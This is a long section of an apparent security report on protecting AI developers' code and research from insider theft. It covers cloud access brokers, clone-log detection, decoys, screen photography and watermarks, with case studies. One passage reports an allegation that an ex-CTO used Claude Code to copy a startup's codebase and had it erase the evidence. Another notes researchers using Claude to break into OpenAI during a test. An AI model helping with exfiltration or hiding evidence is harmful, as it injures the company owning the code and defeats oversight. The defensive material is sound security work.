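A cloud access security broker (CASB) monitors and controls what employees upload to cloud services or share from them. An inline broker sits in the traffic path, like a proxy, and can add the tenant headers itself. Netskope's *Anthropic Claude* explains how to set this up for Claude. An inline broker may also be able to read the account name in a request, which helps with services that don't support tenant headers. It can check a file's contents and block the upload before anything reaches the service.

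The other kind of broker connects to the cloud service through its programming interface. An administrator gives the broker permission to read the company's tenant, and it examines the files, sharing settings and activity logs there. It works regardless of which device an employee used, because it checks what is in the tenant. But the company can't give it permission to read somebody's personal account.

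| Event | Inline broker | Broker connected to the service |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer uploads code to a personal account from a work laptop | Can block it | Can't see it |
| An engineer makes a company file public from a home computer | Can't see it | Can remove the link afterwards |
| Somebody made a file public two years ago | Can't see it unless someone opens it through the broker | Finds it when it scans old files |
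| An app rejects the broker's certificate | Must block the app or let it through unread | Can see changes to company files |

The delay matters far more for code than for weights. Suppose a connected broker removes a public link five minutes after somebody creates it. At 1 TB a day, a thief could download 3.5 GB in that time, which is more than three times the size of the 1 GB repository but less than 0.2 percent of a 2 TB model. Five minutes is an assumption, and the actual delay depends on how quickly the service reports changes.

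A connected broker also creates a risk, because it needs permission to read almost everything. An intruder who takes it over can read the company's files without breaking into a laptop. The company should limit the broker's access to the services it checks, and should monitor what it downloads.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft through a personal account took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined in 2019, worked on the software for Google's AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. They included trade secrets about Google's AI chips, the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The trade secrets in the charges were designs and software rather than model weights.

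Google limited this information to people whose jobs required it, but Ding was one of them. He copied text from the source files into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. The indictment alleges only that this helped him "evade immediate detection". The Department of Justice's announcement of the original charges, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleged that he had evaded Google's DLP systems.

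This kind of copying removes labels and changes the file's hash, but text fingerprints could have matched the PDFs if Google had indexed the originals and checked uploads against them. The indictment states only that Google's DLP system monitored and logged "certain data transfers".

| Date | What happened, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading files |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up emails him about an offer to become its chief technology officer |
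| October 2022 to March 2023 | He is in China, where he meets investors for the start-up |
| 2 May 2023 | The first series of uploads ends |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files from China to a second personal account, and Google detects it |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted all copies |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
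| 29 December 2023 | Google learns that he presented his own start-up in Beijing, locks his laptop, searches his network history and finds the earlier uploads |

The amount of data would not have stood out. The Wire China reports that prosecutors put the total at over 1,200 documents and more than 14,000 pages, which averages about 40 pages a day over the 346 days of the first series. As plain text, it would all take up roughly 54 MB, less than many videos employees send each other.

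Google had the evidence in its logs for 19 months before anyone looked for it. The upload on 2 December gave investigators a reason to search everything Ding had sent out, but they didn't find the earlier files until nearly four weeks later, after learning about his company. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had already signed the statement by then. A full search on 8 December might have uncovered the theft before that download.

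A tenant restriction on Ding's laptop could have blocked his first upload to the personal account. The Google security measures listed in the indictment include two-factor authentication and logs of transfers to Google Drive and Dropbox, but not a block on personal accounts. Such a block may be awkward for Google because its engineers test its consumer products, but it could have made exceptions only for the people who needed them.

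In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description is hardly reassuring for defenders, since the theft went on for almost a year without Google stopping it.

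On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also imposed a fine, which Miller (2026) reports as $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports as $25,000. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

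### OpenAI's allegation about its device files

OpenAI alleged a similar loss in a court filing on 14 October 2026. It said a former employee had sent more than 100 secret files about an unreleased device to personal accounts (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*). The employee had come from Apple, stayed six months and then went back. OpenAI says the employee sent some of the files, including pictures of the device and manufacturing data, just after midnight on their last day. It also alleges that the employee presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives.

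Apple denies the claims. It says it bars new staff from using confidential data from earlier jobs, it found no OpenAI files on its servers, and the phone numbers OpenAI named didn't match the employee's work number. As reported, these denials concern what reached Apple and don't address whether the employee sent files to a personal account. The filing is part of a lawsuit in which Apple accuses OpenAI of taking hardware secrets through former Apple staff, so both companies have an interest in presenting the events in their own favor. OpenAI hasn't filed counterclaims.

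If OpenAI's account is correct, the employee could still send secret files to personal accounts in the last hours of the job. Companies usually know the departure date in advance, so they can block personal accounts and review recent uploads as soon as someone gives notice, and remove access to sensitive files before the final day.

### AI assistants as a way out

An AI coding assistant sends code out as part of its normal work. When an engineer asks it to fix a bug, the program on the laptop sends the request and the relevant files to the provider's servers, where the model runs. An assistant working alone for an hour may read hundreds of files, and the engineer doesn't choose each one.

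This traffic is also large enough to hide a theft. Suppose 500 engineers use assistants that each read a million tokens of code a day, at about four characters per token. That is 2 GB a day, twice the size of the example repository, so the company can't rely on total volume to detect a sudden upload of the whole repository. It has to look at each person's use and at which account receives the code.

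Code sent to a personal AI account stays in a conversation history that the employee can still open after leaving the company. Administrators can close a company account and may be able to review what the employee sent. Business contracts commonly bar the provider from training on customers' code and set a deadline for deleting it, and some customers can arrange for the provider to keep nothing. A shorter retention period leaves less for an intruder at the provider to steal. But if the provider keeps nothing, the company needs its own log of prompts to investigate a leak, and that log is another copy of the code to protect.

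AI developers also face a problem that most customers don't, because the provider of an outside assistant may be a direct competitor and the code may contain the training methods that the two companies compete on. The contract forbids the provider from misusing the code, but the developer can do little to check that it complies.

Running the model on the company's own servers avoids sending prompts to an outside provider. Kimi K3 has 1.56 TB of weights and needs a server with several AI chips, while models small enough to run on a laptop are less capable. The internal assistant should still be subject to the same destination rules as other programs, because if it has internet access, it can put code into a web search or upload it to an outside service.

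### What a ban on outside assistants costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban outside AI assistants at level 4. A ban on all assistants would stop much of the work at the leading laboratories, where AI now writes most of the code. The RAND ban covers only outside assistants, so how much a company loses depends mainly on what it can use instead. A laboratory with one of the best coding models can run that model internally, and loses only the use of a rival's model on the occasions when the rival's is better. A smaller developer may have to replace the best available assistant with an open model.

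According to RAND's figures, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of these improvements would need only roughly 35 percent as much computing power as before.

Suppose a ban slows a team's research by 25 percent. After a year, the team is three months behind where it would have been, while a theft of all its insights would erase up to 12 months of its lead. If only the lead matters, the ban is worthwhile only if it cuts the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 25 percentage points, which is implausible when the same insights can also leave through other routes. If a good internal assistant keeps the slowdown to 2 percent, the ban has to cut the chance by only 2 points. These slowdowns are invented, but they illustrate why a company should have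 a good internal assistant ready before it imposes the ban. Until then, it can apply the ban only to the compartments with its most valuable methods and use company accounts elsewhere.

### The effect on weights and on code

Tenant restrictions on laptops do little to protect weights kept only on servers. Servers also have the problem of shared addresses, because a training cluster may need to reach the company's storage at a cloud provider where a thief can also open an account. Consumer plans with 2 TB of storage, enough for the example model, cost about $10 a month. The rule for servers should therefore name the company's storage accounts as well as the provider's address. Anthropic's block on writing weights to storage outside its perimeter serves this purpose.

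For code and documents, tenant restrictions are among the more useful controls because they don't need to recognise the file. If the service refuses the sign-in, an employee can't upload a PDF of copied notes or an encrypted archive to a personal account. Tenant restrictions work best against careless employees and people who, like Ding, use the most convenient account. A planted insider can look for a service that ignores the header, so the company should block storage sites and AI assistants that don't support it, unless an inline broker can tell personal accounts from company ones.

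Engineers notice the restriction most on GitHub, where many have one personal account for all their public work. GitHub offers its header to companies that give staff managed accounts, and those accounts can't contribute to public projects outside the company. An engineer therefore can't submit a bug fix to a public library from the work laptop. The company can provide a separate machine for open-source work, with no internal code on it, and move approved changes there after review. Contractors who work for several clients need similar arrangements, or a list that permits each client's tenant, though they could then upload the company's files to any tenant on the list.

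## Detecting bulk copying of code repositories

Tenant restrictions limit where an engineer can send code. Before sending code out, the engineer usually has to copy it from the company's code host, such as GitHub or GitLab. Code hosts can log each copy, so a security team can notice somebody collecting far more code than their work requires. These logs do little to protect the weights of large models, because git handles terabyte files badly and companies keep weights elsewhere.

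### What one command copies

A clone copies every file in a repository and the project's full history. A fetch updates an existing copy, so it normally transfers only recent changes. An archive download is a ZIP file of a single version, without the history.

A repository's commit history can be worth more to a rival than the current code. It includes experiments that researchers tried and dropped, often with a note on why, and passwords that remain in old versions of files after someone deleted them from the latest ones.

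Cloning a repository is allowed because git gives every engineer a full copy to work on, and anyone with read permission can do it. The repository host receives a valid login from an approved laptop, and DLP on the laptop doesn't block the clone because the data is coming in.

When an employee clones a repository to a company laptop, the code hasn't left the company yet, so an alert gives the security team time to tighten that laptop's rules. But if an intruder uses a stolen token to clone it to a machine elsewhere, the code has left the company by the time the clone finishes. Accepting connections only from the company's own network addresses makes this kind of theft harder.

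### What GitHub and GitLab record

GitHub logs clones, fetches and pushes (uploads of changes) as "Git events", according to its *Audit log events for your enterprise*. These events don't appear on the log's web page, so administrators have to export them, request them through the programming interface or stream them to another system. GitHub's cloud service keeps them for seven days. It keeps other events for 180 days, according to GitHub's *Viewing the audit logs for organizations in your enterprise account*. GitHub lists ZIP downloads among those other events, so it keeps the record of a download much longer than the record of a clone, even though a clone also copies the repository's history.

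GitHub expected Git events to outnumber all others at any company, according to its *Audit log streaming is now in public beta* (2021). GitLab's *Git fetch actions* proposed streaming fetch events to customers without storing them because of their volume. GitLab can now stream an event whenever a signed-in user pushes, pulls, clones or presses the download button, according to its *Audit event schema and examples*.

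A company that wants a longer record has to collect it in advance, because a GitHub audit log stream covers only activity after somebody turns it on (GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*). If an administrator pauses the stream, GitHub holds the events for a week, and after a pause of three weeks or more it discards the backlog. The security team should therefore set an alarm for when the stream stops sending events. On GitHub's self-hosted version, administrators choose how long to keep the log and can switch Git events on or off (GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*).

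| What investigators need | What GitHub logs for a clone | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Account name | An intruder appears under the employee's name |
| The credential | A hash of the token or key, and its type | Shows which credential, not who was using it |
| The place | Network address | Off by default |
| The program | The name the program gives | A program can give a false name |
| The code | Repository name | No figure for the amount of data |

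GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes how investigators can use the token hash in the audit log to find everything done with a stolen token, without the log storing the token itself. The display of IP addresses is worth turning on before an incident, although GitHub will also show them for events already in the log. According to GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your enterprise*, the log doesn't show addresses for actions by bots or automated systems.

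The log doesn't record data volume, so a clone of the 1 GB main repository looks the same as a clone of an empty test project. The usual measure is therefore the number of distinct repositories a person copies. Duplicate events, which GitHub warns can occur in the stream, don't affect this count.

### An evening with 140 clones

Suppose an engineer on a team of 20 normally accesses 8 repositories a month and never more than 4 in a day. The most any teammate has accessed in a day is 15. One evening the engineer clones 140, more than they would normally access in 17 months.

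A program reads the log and counts the distinct repositories each person has cloned, fetched or downloaded in the previous 24 hours. Fetches have to count because a fetch can transfer a whole repository if the laptop has no earlier copy. The program then compares the total with the person's own daily record and the team's. In this example, the total is 35 times the engineer's record and 9 times the team's. Both comparisons are useful because someone who has just changed projects, or a quiet engineer who suddenly copies 14 repositories, will exceed their own record but not the team's. That may deserve a review but not a phone call at night.

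The simplest alert uses a fixed threshold, such as 50 repositories in 24 hours. A rule based on rarity looks at which repositories they are. It gives no points for one that the person has used in the past 90 days, and otherwise:

points = log₂(team size ÷ team members who have used it, including this person)

A repository that the whole team uses scores 0, one that half the team uses scores 1, and one that nobody else in the team of 20 has touched scores about 4.3. If the 140 repositories include 8 that the whole team uses, 32 that half the team uses and 100 that nobody else uses, the total is 464 points. With an alert threshold of 20 points a day, the fifth of those 100 would trigger the alert.

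| Who | Repositories in a day | Threshold of 50 | Rarity limit of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 140 | Alert | Alert (464 points) |
| A new starter running the team's setup script | 60, all used by the whole team | Alert | No alert (0) |
| A build server | The same 300 every day | Alert every day | No alert (0) |
| An AI coding agent tracing a bug | 70, of which 30 are new to the team | Alert | Alert (130) |
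| A thief with a short list | 5 that nobody else on the team uses | No alert | Alert (22) |

The rarity rule works better for new employees because it can compare them with their team when they have no history of their own. It needs accurate team membership records, and it will raise an alert whenever someone is lent to another project.

Bulk copying is harder to detect when a thief uses a token stolen from a build server, which compiles and tests the code. Most companies would exclude the server from the threshold, and the rarity rule doesn't flag it because it reads the same repositories every day. The thief can therefore copy all 300 repositories without triggering either alert. GitHub's log won't show that the token is being used from a new IP address, so the company should restrict the token to the build network.

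Neither rule can distinguish the AI agent from a thief, because agents search widely and clone fresh copies for each task, often under an engineer's name. GitHub labels agents and bots in many types of event, but it doesn't list those labels among the fields for Git events. A practical solution is to give each agent its own account or token, limited to the repositories its task requires. GitLab records the human behind an agent's session, and GitHub has a preview feature that streams the sessions of its own Copilot agents. A reviewer can use those records to check whether somebody asked for the bug to be traced.

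### GitHub's own repositories

In May 2026 an attacker copied internal repositories from GitHub. The attacker put the number at about 3,800, which GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own findings. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) reports that an employee's device was running a poisoned extension for VS Code, a code editor. According to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*, the extension collected access tokens from the editor, and the attacker used stolen credentials to clone the repositories.

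GitHub detected the compromise on 18 May but didn't say in its statements that month when the cloning started. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) told affected organisations to replace credentials exposed from 11 May onwards, so the attacker may have had anywhere from minutes to a week before detection. It also advised them to look for unexpected cloning, especially by build and service accounts.

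The attacker would have crossed a threshold of 50 after cloning 1.3 percent of the repositories. At one clone every two seconds, that would take under two minutes, and cloning the whole collection would take about two hours. An email alert read the next morning would come too late, so only an automatic limit would have prevented most of the code from being copied.

### A copy that went unnoticed for three months

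Float Technologies, a four-person start-up in Copenhagen, says its former chief technology officer used Anthropic's Claude Code to copy its entire codebase to private accounts and asked the assistant to erase the evidence. *Claude Code Helped a Startup's Ex-CTO Copy Its Entire Codebase* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on about 3 GB of chat logs left on the work laptop.

The request dates from 14 January 2026. *初创科技公司CTO偷走公司全部代码，帮他干活的AI反手破案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the founders decided to dismiss the officer on 14 April over AI credits worth up to $100,000, and found the logs only after getting the laptop back. These are allegations by the company, which has sued and gone to the police.

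Comparing each person's activity with their team's would not have helped at a company this small, where the chief technology officer has good reason to access every repository. Code arriving at an account outside the company would have been a clearer sign, which falls under the controls on personal accounts. GitHub keeps its record of clones for only seven days, so the January record had long expired by April.

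The leading AI developers have reported little about thefts from their repositories. In September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They were testing OpenAI's security and stole nothing, but a thief could have used the same route.

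### Claude Code's source left in a release

The best-documented loss of source code from an AI developer occurred in March 2026, when Anthropic mistakenly published a debugging file for Claude Code, called a source map, on npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. The loss did not involve cloning a private repository. Developers compress JavaScript before release, and a source map translates it back into the original code so that engineers can trace errors.

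The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the exposed Claude Code source map file on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The exposure had lasted about a day before Shou, an outsider, raised the alarm. The source map gave access to nearly 2,000 files, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Anthropic withdrew the package, but this could achieve very little because people had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

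Repository monitoring had nothing unusual to detect, because the build system read the code it always reads and the company meant to upload a package to npm. Destination rules wouldn't have helped either, because a company that publishes on npm has to allow uploads there. A check on the finished package would have helped, by comparing its files with an approved list and blocking publication if it found a source map or a sudden jump in size. The source map in this case was about 60 MB, so the check could easily have caught it.

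The check has to run before every release. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that Anthropic had fixed a similar exposure in 2025, but the fault came back. The check adds a few seconds to each release and occasionally causes disagreement when engineers add a legitimate new type of file, so it is among the controls that take the least time and effort.

### Limiting what one account can take

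Restricting access to each repository does the most to limit the size of a theft. If the engineer in the example could read only the 40 repositories that the team uses, the engineer could not copy the other 100, even if no alert fired.

Making tokens expire after a few hours limits how long a stolen one works. This protects well against theft from old files or backups, but poorly against malware on a user's laptop, which can use the token immediately and steal its replacement the next morning.

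A rate limit stops the copying while it is under way. GitLab's version counts the unique repositories a user downloads, clones or forks (copies within the code host), and can automatically ban a user who exceeds the limit, according to *Git abuse rate limit (administration)*. Administrators can set a limit of up to 10,000 repositories over a period of up to ten days. With a limit of 50 a day, about 90 of the 140 repositories in the example would not be copied. It is sensible to start with notifications alone while finding a limit that suits the company's engineers, because a ban during an outage could lock out the person trying to fix it.

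The limit doesn't apply to administrators or to the deploy tokens and deploy keys that automated systems use as credentials. This exemption makes those tokens and keys attractive to a thief. The version of the limit for individual groups of projects does cover build job tokens (GitLab's *Git abuse rate limit*).

When someone gives notice, the review of their recent uploads should also cover the repositories they have copied. GitHub keeps Git events in its audit log for only seven days, so a 90-day review requires streaming those events to separate storage. Without the stored events, the review would miss anyone who copied the code two weeks before resigning.

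### Decoy repositories and planted credentials

A decoy repository has a plausible name and contents but no use, so almost any clone of it is suspicious. Decoys are more likely to catch a thief who copies many repositories. Suppose a company has 1,000 repositories, including 5 decoys. A thief who copies all of them is certain to take a decoy, one who copies 140 at random has a 53 percent chance of taking at least one, and one who copies 5 at random has only about a 2.5 percent chance. If 10 of the repositories were decoys, the chance for the thief who copies 140 would rise to 78 percent.

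Thieves should open a decoy named after a secret training project more often than if they chose at random, but insiders may know that no such project exists. Backup programs, search tools and AI agents will also open the decoys, so the security team has to exclude their accounts from the alerts or hide the decoys from them.

A planted credential is a fake password or access key, placed in real code, that raises an alert when anyone tries to use it. Unlike a decoy repository, it still works after the code has left the company. If every repository contains a different key, the alert also shows which repository leaked. Planted credentials can detect intruders like the ones at GitHub, who may search stolen code for keys to other systems. They won't detect a rival who only wants to read the training code, because that rival will never try the key. The company's own scanners for exposed passwords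 will keep finding the fakes, so the company has to keep a secret list of them.

### What splitting a shared codebase costs

Many companies keep most of their code in a single large repository, which a thief can take with one clone. Counting the repositories each person clones won't detect this. Git lets users download only selected folders to save time and disk space, but this feature doesn't restrict what they may read.

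When there is only one repository, the security team can still look for a second full clone by someone who already has a copy, since that person would normally only fetch new changes. New laptops cause false alarms, as do AI agents and remote workspaces that start from a fresh copy each time.

Splitting the repository restores both the access limits and the counting, but it adds to engineers' work every week. In a shared repository, an engineer who renames a function can correct every use of it in a single change. After a split, the same job takes a separately reviewed change in each repository that uses the function, and the software may not work until all of them are merged. Suppose 500 engineers make 5 changes a week each, and one change in ten now has to be made in three repositories. That adds 500 reviews a week, or one per engineer. Engineers also can no longer search all the code at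 once, so they may duplicate code another team has already written.

Small compartments reduce this burden, and engineers outside a compartment can often work with a compiled version of its code. This is harder to arrange for Python, which usually runs from readable source, and it makes bugs that cross the compartment boundary harder to find.

### What the logs miss

Slow copying stays under any daily limit. Someone who copies one unfamiliar repository a week needs almost three years to collect 140, and never scores more than 4.3 points in a day. A second limit of 50 points over 90 days would catch this after twelve weeks. It would also flag many people who have changed teams, so it suits a monthly review better than an urgent alert.

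An insider who steals only the code they work on doesn't need to clone anything, because their laptop already has a copy. The code host can't detect copying from that laptop to another device, so the company has to rely on the endpoint agent.

People can also read code in the browser, which leaves none of the clone, fetch or download events that these rules count. Programs can read files one at a time through GitHub's API, and GitHub streams only the requests it considers relevant to security, and only after an administrator has turned the feature on. The company could log page views at its own proxy, but engineers open hundreds of files a day for their work. In that log, an engineer who reads the one file that explains a training method, and remembers or photographs it, looks the same as a colleague fixing a bug.

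## Screen photographs, memory and on-screen watermarks

Photographing a screen copies no file and sends nothing over the company's network, so it doesn't show up in DLP software or repository logs. This route, in which information leaves through eyes, cameras, microphones or memory, is called the analog hole. A company can't close it completely because engineers have to see code to work on it, but very little data can get out this way.

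A screen can show about 4 KB of code, but many lines are short, so a photograph captures roughly 3 KB. Twenty-four photographs hold about 70 KB, enough for a training recipe or a program's most important routine. Capturing one terabyte of weights would take more than 300 million photographs.

| Asset | Photographs | Time at one a second | Time at 32 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research note, 50 KB | 17 | 17 seconds | 32 minutes |
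| Code repository, 1 GB | 333,000 | 4 days | 14 months |
| Model weights, 2 TB | 667 million | 21 years | 2,400 years |

The last column uses the pace alleged in a criminal case described below. A camera can easily capture a research note. It can also capture the few files that a rival would want most, but not, realistically, a whole repository. Weights are safe from cameras as long as they stay on servers. Software could display data as dense patterns that hold more than text, but a thief would have to run it on a machine that can read the weights. A picture sent from that machine to a laptop counts towards the bandwidth cap.

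A microphone can capture about as many words as a short series of photographs. People speaking at 150 words a minute say 9,000 words in an hour-long meeting, slightly more than the 8,000 in the research note.

### Photographs of chip designs

In February 2026 a federal grand jury charged three engineers in California, a married couple and the wife's sister, with stealing chip secrets from Google and other companies. According to the *Indictment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the wife worked at Google and sent more than 300 of its files, including secrets about the security of the Pixel phone processor, to a messaging app between August 2021 and July 2023. Google's DLP systems logged transfers to such apps. Its security systems detected her uploads in July 2023, and the company interviewed her and cut off her access. On 18 August she signed a statement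 that she had not shared the files with anyone.

Prosecutors say the photographs began five days later. The husband worked for another chip designer, called Company 2 in the indictment, which made Snapdragon processors, a Qualcomm brand. The wife's phone was allegedly used to photograph his work screens from August 2023 until March 2024. About 24 photographs, some showing trade secrets, were taken with it over 45 minutes on the evening of 6 December. The couple flew to Iran the next day, and at least 19 of the photographs were opened on her laptop there.

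The FBI searched the family's home in March 2024 and seized a laptop containing more than 800 photographs of screens showing Google's or Company 2's material. If each photograph shows 3 KB of text, together they hold about 2.4 MB.

The prosecutors say the photography was a way to avoid detection. The dates fit that explanation, since the photographs started soon after Google caught the file transfers. But the dated photographs show Company 2's screens, so they are little evidence of how well Google's controls worked. The wife didn't work for Company 2 and took the December photographs after 10:30 at night, so she probably took them at home, where a ban on phones in Company 2's offices would not have stopped her.

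These allegations have not been tested at trial. The charges are conspiracy, theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction, with maximum sentences of 10 years for each theft or conspiracy count and 20 for obstruction. The law presumes all three defendants innocent, as the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California notes in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The husband pleaded not guilty in March 2026, and the judge released all three on bond, according to Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets*.

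### A recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the device had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

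The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. According to the complaint, cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. The complaint also says he asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms and executives' locations, and security staff found a second, similar recorder in his unattended bag, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*.

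Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* that OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. That leaves open what the recorder captured, because a meeting can reveal a research method without anyone opening a file.

The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. Prosecutors have said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they haven't charged him with espionage (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On 24 November a judge granted him $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

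Rules for USB devices on laptops don't cover a port on a television. A company can lock its meeting rooms, cover or disable spare ports and search the rooms regularly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add radio monitoring and searches for unknown connected devices at level 4. These can find a bug that transmits, but are likely to miss one that only stores sound until somebody collects it. Soundproof walls, another level 4 measure, don't prevent a device inside the room from recording.

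### Visible watermarks

A visible watermark repeats the user's name, the device's name and the time in pale text across the whole screen, so a photograph of any large part of the screen will include them. A company that finds the photograph online can read the user's name from it.

An on-screen watermark is more reliable in a remote workspace, where the server can add it to the screen image before that image reaches the laptop. If an agent on the laptop draws the watermark, someone with administrator rights may be able to switch it off.

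An on-screen watermark shows the account holder's name, but someone else may have taken the photograph. In the alleged thefts from Company 2, a watermark would have shown the husband's name, although the phone belonged to his wife. If an intruder takes over an employee's account, the watermark likewise shows that employee's name in every picture.

Pale watermark text makes the code in front of it tiring to read and can be a serious obstacle for people with poor eyesight. A company can limit watermarks to its most sensitive documents and let staff adjust the contrast, within a range where a camera still picks up the watermark.

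### How a hidden watermark survives a camera

A hidden watermark stores a short identifier in changes to the screen image that the user doesn't notice. For 500 employees, 9 bits can give everyone a unique number, and another 14 can record the hour of the year. The software divides the screen into blocks and makes each one slightly lighter or darker to represent a 1 or a 0. It repeats the 23-bit pattern in several places.

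To recover the identifier, investigators straighten the photograph so that the screen is rectangular again. They then align it with the grid of blocks, read a bit from each block and compare the copies of the identifier. Newer systems replace the fixed blocks with two neural networks, one that hides the identifier and one that reads it. Developers train the two together on images with simulated blur, glare and tilt, so the first network learns to make changes that the second can still find after a camera has distorted them.

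In 2020, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published StegaStamp, a system that hid 56-bit messages in pictures and read them from photographs of prints and screens. Those pictures had plenty of texture to hide small changes. The same changes would be easier to see in a code editor, which is mostly one flat colour, and making them fainter would make the message harder to recover.

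Distance and angle also affect how well a camera captures the mark. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter as many camera pixels for each block, and photographing a screen from 60 degrees to one side halves its apparent width. The screen's pixels can interfere with the camera's and produce stripes, which vary with the display. Code is easier to photograph than the mark because its letters stand out sharply from the background, so the code can be readable in a photograph even when the mark is lost.

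A recovery rate therefore applies only to the screens, cameras and positions tested. The next table shows how often investigators would recover all 23 bits if the camera corrupted a given share of them at random. When they have nine copies, they take the majority value for each bit.

| Bits misread | Success with one copy | Success with nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 98% |
| 20% | 0.6% | 63% |
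| 30% | 0.03% | 9% |

Real results are likely to be worse, because blur or glare can spoil several copies at once. Before relying on a product, a company should photograph its own screens with common phones, in light and dark mode, from several distances and angles.

With 500 employees and 512 possible numbers, almost every wrong number belongs to another employee, so a misreading could implicate the wrong person. Adding 16 check bits, calculated from the other 23 bits, would let only about one random misreading in 65,000 pass as genuine. The longer message takes up more of the screen, so fewer copies fit.

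### What watermarks can and can't achieve

Both types of mark can help identify the source of a photograph if the company obtains the picture itself, but neither prevents someone from taking it. Ordinary phones can turn a photograph of a page into text that carries no mark, so someone can defeat both types by passing on only the text or a summary of it. Watermarks in model weights have a similar limitation, because the company can't read them without the stolen file.

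Experiments such as StegaStamp support the claim that hidden marks can identify a source, at least under test conditions. Deterrence is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how many photographs staff would have taken without the marks. Visible marks could plausibly deter careless people, such as an engineer who is about to post a picture of a funny error message and sees their own name across it. A planted insider is more likely to plan around the mark.

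The chip case gives some reason for doubt. The two sisters had signed confidentiality agreements and taken several training courses at Google, and each later signed a statement about Google's files that prosecutors say was false. If the allegations are true, formal warnings didn't deter them. But a single prosecution isn't evidence about the people who were deterred, because they never appeared in court.

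### Keeping cameras out

To prevent photographs of the screen, a company has to keep cameras away from it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave most measures for this until level 4.

| Measure | RAND level | Effect | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking screenshots | 3 | Prevents copies made by software on the same device | Harder to report bugs and prepare slides |
| Watermarks on documents | 3 | Help trace a leaked copy | Visible marks make text harder to read |
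| Privacy filters | 4 | Stop people at the side from reading the screen | Darker screens, and colleagues can't read along |
| Phone-free rooms | 4 | Remove ordinary cameras and recorders | No personal calls or messages at the desk |
| Exit screening | 4 | Can find drives, papers and hidden devices | Queues and searches |
| Altered copies | 4 | Help trace a leaked document | Staff may trust documents less |

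Privacy filters address an easy kind of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers looked at screens and desks and captured sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts. Almost half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The study was sponsored by 3M, which makes privacy filters and so has an interest in such results. A filter doesn't block the view of someone directly behind the user, or stop the user from photographing the screen with their own phone.

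A phone-free room needs lockers outside and a rule that covers phones, watches and glasses with cameras. Staff who confirm logins on a phone need a hardware key instead, and everyone needs a landline where family can reach them. Some hearing aids and glucose monitors connect to phones, so the company has to approve medical devices in advance rather than leave the decision to a guard.

Checking people for phones as they enter works better than checking them as they leave, because a phone can send a photograph within seconds. Exit screening is more useful for drives and paper. If 100 people leave at the same time and one guard spends 30 seconds on each, the last person gets out after 50 minutes, so a large team needs several guards or staggered hours.

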